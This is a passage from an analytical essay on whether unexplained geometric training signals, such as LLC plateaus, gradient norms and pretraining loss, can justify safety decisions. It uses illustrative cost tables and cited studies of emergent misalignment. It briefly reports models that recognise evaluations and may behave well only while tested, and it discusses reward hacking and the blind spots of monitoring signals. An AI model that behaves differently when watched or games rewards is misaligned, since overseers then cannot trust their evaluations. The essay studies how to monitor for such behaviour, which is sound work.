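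Restoring the measurements also doesn't restore the earlier model. The two-layer language model has only 16 attention heads, so μ contains 16 numbers, and very different models could share them. As with the swapped filters, even a complete set of geometric measurements can be the same for opposite behaviours. The risk grows if the developer keeps adjusting the data until the numbers look right, because they would then be selecting models for good measurements, including any in which the unwanted behaviour had survived in a form the measurements miss. The signal would also become less useful as a warning later in the same run.

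Side effects would be harder to find as well. RM-Bench has a category for harmless questions that sound dangerous, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered that their reward model had begun to favour refusals. They also knew to look for short refusals because they were penalising length, a clue that a developer who doesn't know what they are undoing wouldn't have.

They could do some checks without naming what had formed. They could measure the components again after retraining to see whether the geometry changed as planned. In one of the two bracket interventions, it did not. They could also compare the new model's predictions with the earlier checkpoint's on a large sample of text and find the passages where the two differ most. If the undoing worked, those differences should reflect only what the model has usefully learned since that checkpoint, but someone would have to read the passages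 to find out.

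## Which safety decisions an unnamed change can justify

When a geometric signal changes sharply partway through a training run and nobody knows why, the developer can respond in several ways. Some of these are far more wasteful than others if the change turns out to be harmless.

| Decision | Cost if the change was harmless | What the developer has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep extra checkpoints | Some storage | Roughly when the change happened |
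| Run evaluations | Computing time and staff time | Which behaviours to test for |
| Call in interpreters | Skilled work, by people or AI agents | Where in the model to start |
| Pause the run or roll it back | Idle hardware, lost training, a later release | That the risk outweighs these losses |
| Approve release | None, because the harm comes from approving wrongly | How the model will behave in use |

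Keeping a checkpoint takes so few resources that almost any signal justifies it. Because LLC plateaus show up late, the developer has to save checkpoints regularly and use the signal to decide which ones to keep. More demanding responses, such as interpreting the change or rolling back the run, require a checkpoint from before the change.

An alarm can be a reason to test, interpret or stop, but a developer needs evidence that nothing is wrong before approving a release.

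### A calculation with invented numbers

The following example is purely illustrative. A developer divides training into equal intervals, and a dangerous change occurs in 2% of them. The alarm fires in 90% of the dangerous intervals and in 20% of the rest. In 1,000 intervals we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 196 | 784 | 980 |
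| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

Of the 214 alarms, 18 are real, so the chance of danger after an alarm is about 8.4%. That is four times the starting rate, but more than nine in ten alarms are still false.

Now suppose an evaluation costs 1, missing a dangerous change costs 100, and evaluations always catch the danger. The expected cost per interval depends on when the developer evaluates:

| Policy | Cost of evaluations | Cost of missed dangers | Total |
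| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never evaluate | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Evaluate 21.4% of intervals at random | 0.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Evaluate every interval | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Evaluate only after an alarm | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Using the alarm more than halves the expected loss of the best policy without it, even though nobody knows what any alarm is about. However, the table leaves out the work of measuring the signal. The alarm saves 0.59 per interval compared with evaluating everything, so it is worth using only if measuring the signal takes less than 0.59 of the work of an evaluation. This could be a problem for the LLC, which takes a lot of computation to estimate even for a small model.

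Stopping the run at every alarm is much harder to justify. If a stop costs *S* and always averts the danger, this policy costs 0.214*S* + 0.2 per interval. It beats doing nothing only if *S* is below about 8.4, and it beats evaluating after alarms only if a stop is cheaper than an evaluation. If a stop costs 20, for example, stopping at every alarm costs 4.48 per interval, more than twice as much as ignoring the alarms. Evaluating first and stopping only when the evaluation finds a danger costs 0.77.

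An action that would avert the danger is worth taking when the loss it causes is less than the probability of danger times the loss from a miss. If a miss means a loss of 100 and the probability of danger after an alarm is 8.4%, the alarm justifies any such action with a loss below 8.4. Justifying a stop with a larger loss requires either a better alarm or a larger potential loss from a miss. If a miss meant a loss of 10,000, the same alarm would justify a stop with a loss of up to 840, but evaluating every interval would then be better than evaluating only after alarms.

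It is optimistic to assume that evaluations always catch the danger. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents investigate 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during that test.

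If evaluations catch only half of the dangers, the expected loss is 2 whether a developer evaluates every interval or none, and 1.31 if it evaluates only after alarms. But a clean result after an alarm is no longer enough reason to treat the interval as safe, because 9 of the 205 intervals with an alarm and a clean result (4.4%) are dangerous, more than twice the rate before the alarm. In this case, the developer should call in interpreters, who can examine the change without relying on the model to misbehave during a test.

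All three rates in the example depend on labels. Someone has to have classified earlier intervals by what the model became able or inclined to do before the developer can know that 2% are dangerous, or that the alarm fires in 90% of those. There may be few dangerous intervals to learn from. In this calculation, if evaluations are perfect, evaluating only after alarms is better than evaluating everything when the alarm catches more than about 60% of dangerous changes. Suppose it caught nine of the ten that the developer knows about. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Its lower end is below 60%, so this record would not quite show that the developer can skip the other evaluations.

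### What silence is worth

In the example, only 2 of the 786 intervals without an alarm are dangerous, so the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated risk from 2% to about 0.25%. But this depends on the 90% detection rate, and nobody has measured such a rate for the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale developments to stand out as stages, while the changes developers fear most may affect behaviour only in rare situations. If the alarm caught 30% of dangerous changes, its absence would lower the estimated risk to just 1.75%.

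An alarm is useful on much weaker evidence. With the same 30% detection rate, the risk after an alarm is about 3%, which is still more than enough to justify an evaluation if a miss is 100 times as bad as having to run one. The risk when there is no alarm is also high enough to justify an evaluation, so a developer with such a weak signal should evaluate every interval and use the alarms to decide where to look first or most closely.

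This asymmetry matters most for release. Suppose the original 90% alarm monitors a run of 100 intervals, and a perfect evaluation follows every alarm. If the intervals are independent, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one dangerous change passed without an alarm. A risk that seems small enough to continue training for one more interval can be too large for release once it has accumulated over the whole run.

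A signal can also stay flat during a real change. Barez and colleagues warn against treating a flat derivative of the loss as evidence that no transition occurred, since most transitions are too small to affect the total loss. They also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed copying behaviour gradually, and their small contributions added up to a sharp change in the model. An alarm set to detect a jump in any single head might have missed that change.

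*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) describes a case where the lack of a warning was even more misleading. Dong trained small language models on ordinary text and later added passages of repeated tokens, which normally teach a model to copy. The longer Dong waited before adding them, the longer the models took to learn copying, and after a critical point they never did. The loss on held-out text kept falling smoothly throughout, so someone watching it would have thought the run was healthy while the model was losing the ability to learn copying.

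Dong traced the damage to the weights that determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Resetting only those weights restored the ability to learn copying in all six attempts, while resetting the weights that determine what information the heads pass on never did. Dong did not measure the LLC, so it could have changed during this period without any sign in the loss.

The result also affects which responses are reversible. A developer worried about an alarm might hold back some data, planning to add it later, and continue training on the rest. In Dong's models, that plan would have failed if the developer had waited too long. Keeping an earlier checkpoint protects against this, but without one, a decision to change the data may be permanent.

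### Detecting a change before it matters

A signal gives warning only if it changes while there is still time to act. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective and say that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

Matching a finished curve to known events makes the signal look better than it might be in use, because bends that match no event are easy to leave out. A fairer test would fix the alarm rule, apply it to a new run and record the time of every alarm before anyone evaluated the checkpoints. This test would be practical on a small model.

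Changes inside a model can come before changes in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the heads delayed the improvement. In another, the circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still flat. So there can be time for a warning. But the researchers were looking for grammar and recall, and they found these early signs by going back over saved checkpoints.

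Dong comes closer to prediction. The theory behind it treats a capability as a circuit with several necessary parts, and holds that having all but one of them is worth almost nothing. The missing parts have to line up at the same time, which happens by chance at a rate of

rate = sites × attempts × drive × e^(−β*K*) − destruction.

Here *K* is the number of missing parts. The other factors are how many places in the network could hold the circuit, how often training tries them, how strongly the data reward the circuit and how quickly training breaks up partial versions. If we ignore that breakup, each missing part multiplies the waiting time by e^β. In one of Dong's toy tasks β was 1.75, so each part made the wait nearly six times as long. In real language models β was about 0.23, so each part made the wait only about 26% longer.

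Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, froze them, and then estimated when a capability would arrive in six other models, using measurements taken before it did. The median error was 5%, or 50 steps for a capability that arrives at step 1,000. The error depends on the rule for deciding when a capability has arrived, but its median stayed between 4.4% and 13% under six versions of the rule.

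This is evidence of prediction on models not used in the fit. It is not quite a live forecast, because these public models had already finished training. In separate experiments, Dong made a capability appear at a chosen time in a run by raising the share of relevant data. The capability formed in all ten runs above a certain share and in none of the twelve below it.

The prediction relies on labels, though. Dong measured when induction arrived by how strongly the best head attended to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The early sign was how strongly the best head attended to the previous token, which is the first half of the induction circuit. Researchers know to measure this because others had already worked out how the circuit works. When Dong tried 200 randomly chosen heads instead, the error was 42.5%, no better than guessing.

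Researchers could test label-free signals by keeping Dong's procedure but replacing the previous-token score with the refined LLC of every head, then checking whether the error is closer to 5% or to 42.5%. An error closer to 5% would show that geometry can forecast when a capability will arrive without a description of the circuit, although someone would still have to specify the capability.

Barez and colleagues also report a predictor of reward hacking, which occurs when a model scores highly without doing what people wanted. The predictor used the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the model's outputs and how far the model's behaviour had drifted during training. It scored 0.82, meaning it would rank a case that led to reward hacking above one that did not about 82% of the time. Researchers can measure these three quantities without naming a mechanism, but the predictor had to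 learn from cases that people had already labelled as reward hacking. Labelling past outcomes may be a more realistic goal than avoiding labels altogether.

### Emergent misalignment

The most direct evidence on warnings of harmful behaviour comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The change can seem sudden, so several groups have looked for an internal signal that accompanies it.

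One candidate signal is the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current parameters. It needs no labels and takes almost no extra compute to record, because training already computes the gradient. Arnold and Lörch (2025) compared it with measures of the model's behaviour. According to Truong's *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked.

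A signal that peaks before the harmful behaviour appears could serve as a warning, but a developer who ran evaluations at the peak might find nothing wrong and dismiss it. Developers should therefore repeat the evaluations for some time after an alarm. How long they should continue depends on the usual delay between the peak and the behaviour, which they can learn only by measuring that behaviour in earlier runs.

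Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on whether the signal is reliable at all. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available language model, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They asked it eight harmless questions, collected 50 answers to each and had another model judge them. Training on the risky advice produced broad misalignment, but the gradient norm showed no clear spike apart from one around step 200, which they regard as spurious.

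They also measured how sharply the parameters' path turned. At each step, they compared the direction to the parameters five steps earlier with the direction to the parameters five steps later. The measure is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it reverses. It spiked around step 200 in the first phase of training, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, it rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

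One weakness is that Rao and colleagues seem to have compared a spike in one model, which had a single small set of trainable weights, with the behaviour of another model that had many more trainable weights. The general lack of a pattern is more convincing, since they saw it in both set-ups. Neither measurement is an LLC, so other geometric signals might work better. Still, researchers had proposed these signals for this very behaviour, and the signals failed in a fairly similar experiment.

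The behavioural results were also fragile. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then resisted further misalignment. This was largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A developer who had calibrated an alarm on the first version of the experiment would have tied the alarm partly to answer length.

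### What laboratories act on

Dong writes that leading AI developers, under their safety frameworks, run evaluations at intervals and react to the results. In such a system, people decide on and name in advance the dangerous capabilities that will trigger a reaction.

A safety policy can set a trigger based on a danger without identifying the mechanism behind it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a policy with a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read this as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based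 on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

This trigger applies without anyone having to find a circuit. But its meaning comes from the threshold, which refers to a specific worry about AI speeding up its own development. A plateau in the local learning coefficient (LLC) isn't tied to any such worry.

Barez and colleagues propose a procedure that could use either kind of signal. Developers would choose a quantity to monitor, set its acceptable range in advance, intervene if it leaves that range, and then evaluate the model again. They could intervene by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

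An unnamed quantity could be used in the first two steps. The last step is harder, because Barez and colleagues want developers to check that the targeted capability is gone and does not return. A developer with no target capability can check only whether the signal is back within its range. That would not show that the model's behaviour is back to what it was, and the same is true of undoing a structure through patterning.

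### A jump in pretraining loss

In November 2026, an unlabelled signal led people to investigate. The signal was the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss is not a geometric signal, because it measures only the height of the loss landscape at the model's parameters and not the shape around them. The comparison was also between finished models, not checkpoints within a run. But like the LLC, loss can change sharply without showing what a model has learned.

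*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the text came from the company's own code, and that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. It would be hard to guess from those numbers that only the later model could do new mathematics.

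In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, excluding an internal model's. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A computer can find this change in slope without any information about mathematics or code. The three METR researchers then discussed its possible causes and what further data would help.

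Several explanations fit the same break. AI systems may have been speeding up the research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits mainly long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly automation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the timing fits what was already public. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it succeeded, two years of ordinary research produced gains all at once. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

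The break might also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern about this and OpenAI's admission that the set of test text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. It is unclear whether the figures correct for this change.

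These explanations call for different responses, because acceleration caused mostly by AI systems may sustain itself, while a backlog of human research can speed up progress only once. The signal doesn't show which explanation is right, but it gave people a good reason to investigate. Microsoft reported a loss measurement for one of its own models on the same text, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Low-effort responses to an alarm should follow this example, with more people taking measurements that they can compare.

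Pachocki also wants to use the loss for a much more consequential decision. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on the loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

People can argue for such a limit without knowing which capabilities lie beyond it. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know which, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". If that is right, acting only after a model fails an evaluation could be too late. But this expectation comes from earlier models whose capabilities people had tested and named. A falling loss seems dangerous because it has come with skills such as hacking in the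 past.

Another serious problem with using the loss as a limit is that it does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone reassured by a steady loss would have missed the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

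A limit on the loss could make this problem worse. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that developers who could not lower the loss further would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Capabilities would then rise while the loss stayed within the limit. A limit on the LLC would carry a similar risk if developers could change a model's behaviour without changing its LLC.

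### Decisions that might need no name

Actions that take few resources and can be reversed are the clearest case in which a geometric signal might be enough. Without a theory of what has changed, a developer can keep a checkpoint, repeat the standard evaluations or measure the signal again with different settings. Even these actions depend partly on earlier evaluations. The standard tests cover certain behaviours because people have found or feared them before, and the developer thinks the signal is worth responding to because training has produced dangerous capabilities in the past.

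An unnamed change gives stronger grounds for a decision when a training run departs from one the developer has already vetted. Suppose a company trains a model, tests it thoroughly and then repeats the same recipe with small changes. If the two runs' LLC curves separate at step 20,000, the earlier tests may not apply to the new model. The company can then decide not to carry over its earlier approval, even if it doesn't know what the difference is. The signal can only remove reassurance that came from those tests.

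To use this rule, the company has to know how much ordinary runs differ. If it has vetted *n* runs and the new run is of the same kind, the chance that the new run has the most extreme value is 1/(*n* + 1). With four vetted runs, a rule that reacts to a new extreme would give a false alarm 20% of the time. Lowering this to 5% would take 19 vetted runs, which is feasible for small models and short periods of fine-tuning, but a company is unlikely to repeat its largest training run 19 times.

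Another label-free comparison needs only two models and measures the loss along a straight line between their parameters. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates the models. Barez and colleagues say that a barrier suggests the two models work differently, but that the absence of one does not guarantee they work the same way. A barrier could therefore give a developer reason to repeat the evaluations, but a flat path would not justify skipping them. Before acting on a barrier, the developer would have to rule out that it arises only because the two networks store the same units in a different order.

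The same limit applies to matching LLC curves, because the harm filter and the weapon filter had identical curves. A run that stays close to a vetted run in every geometric measurement still needs its own evaluations before release. Those evaluations can perhaps be shorter if runs with matching curves turn out to usually behave alike.

The most ambitious option is a rule that the developer must stop at each boundary between stages until someone has explained what the model learned since the last one. This would shift the burden of proof to those who want to continue. The developer wouldn't need to label the boundary itself, and the rule would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

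The rule would currently stop almost every run, because stages such as LM5 remain unexplained even in a two-layer model. In the illustrative example, stopping at every alarm was worthwhile only if a stop took less work than about eight evaluations (a threshold of about 8.4). The rule becomes practical if explaining a stage gets easy enough to bring a stop below that threshold. Cammarata's results on neurons give some reason to hope for this, although easy interpretation would also make the boundary itself less important.

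The rule would also need a standard for what counts as an explanation. Without one, a team in a hurry could write "convergence" next to the stage and restart the run. The standard could require that the explanation predict the model's behavior on untried inputs and that someone outside the team check the predictions. The decision to continue would then depend on evaluations and human concepts again.
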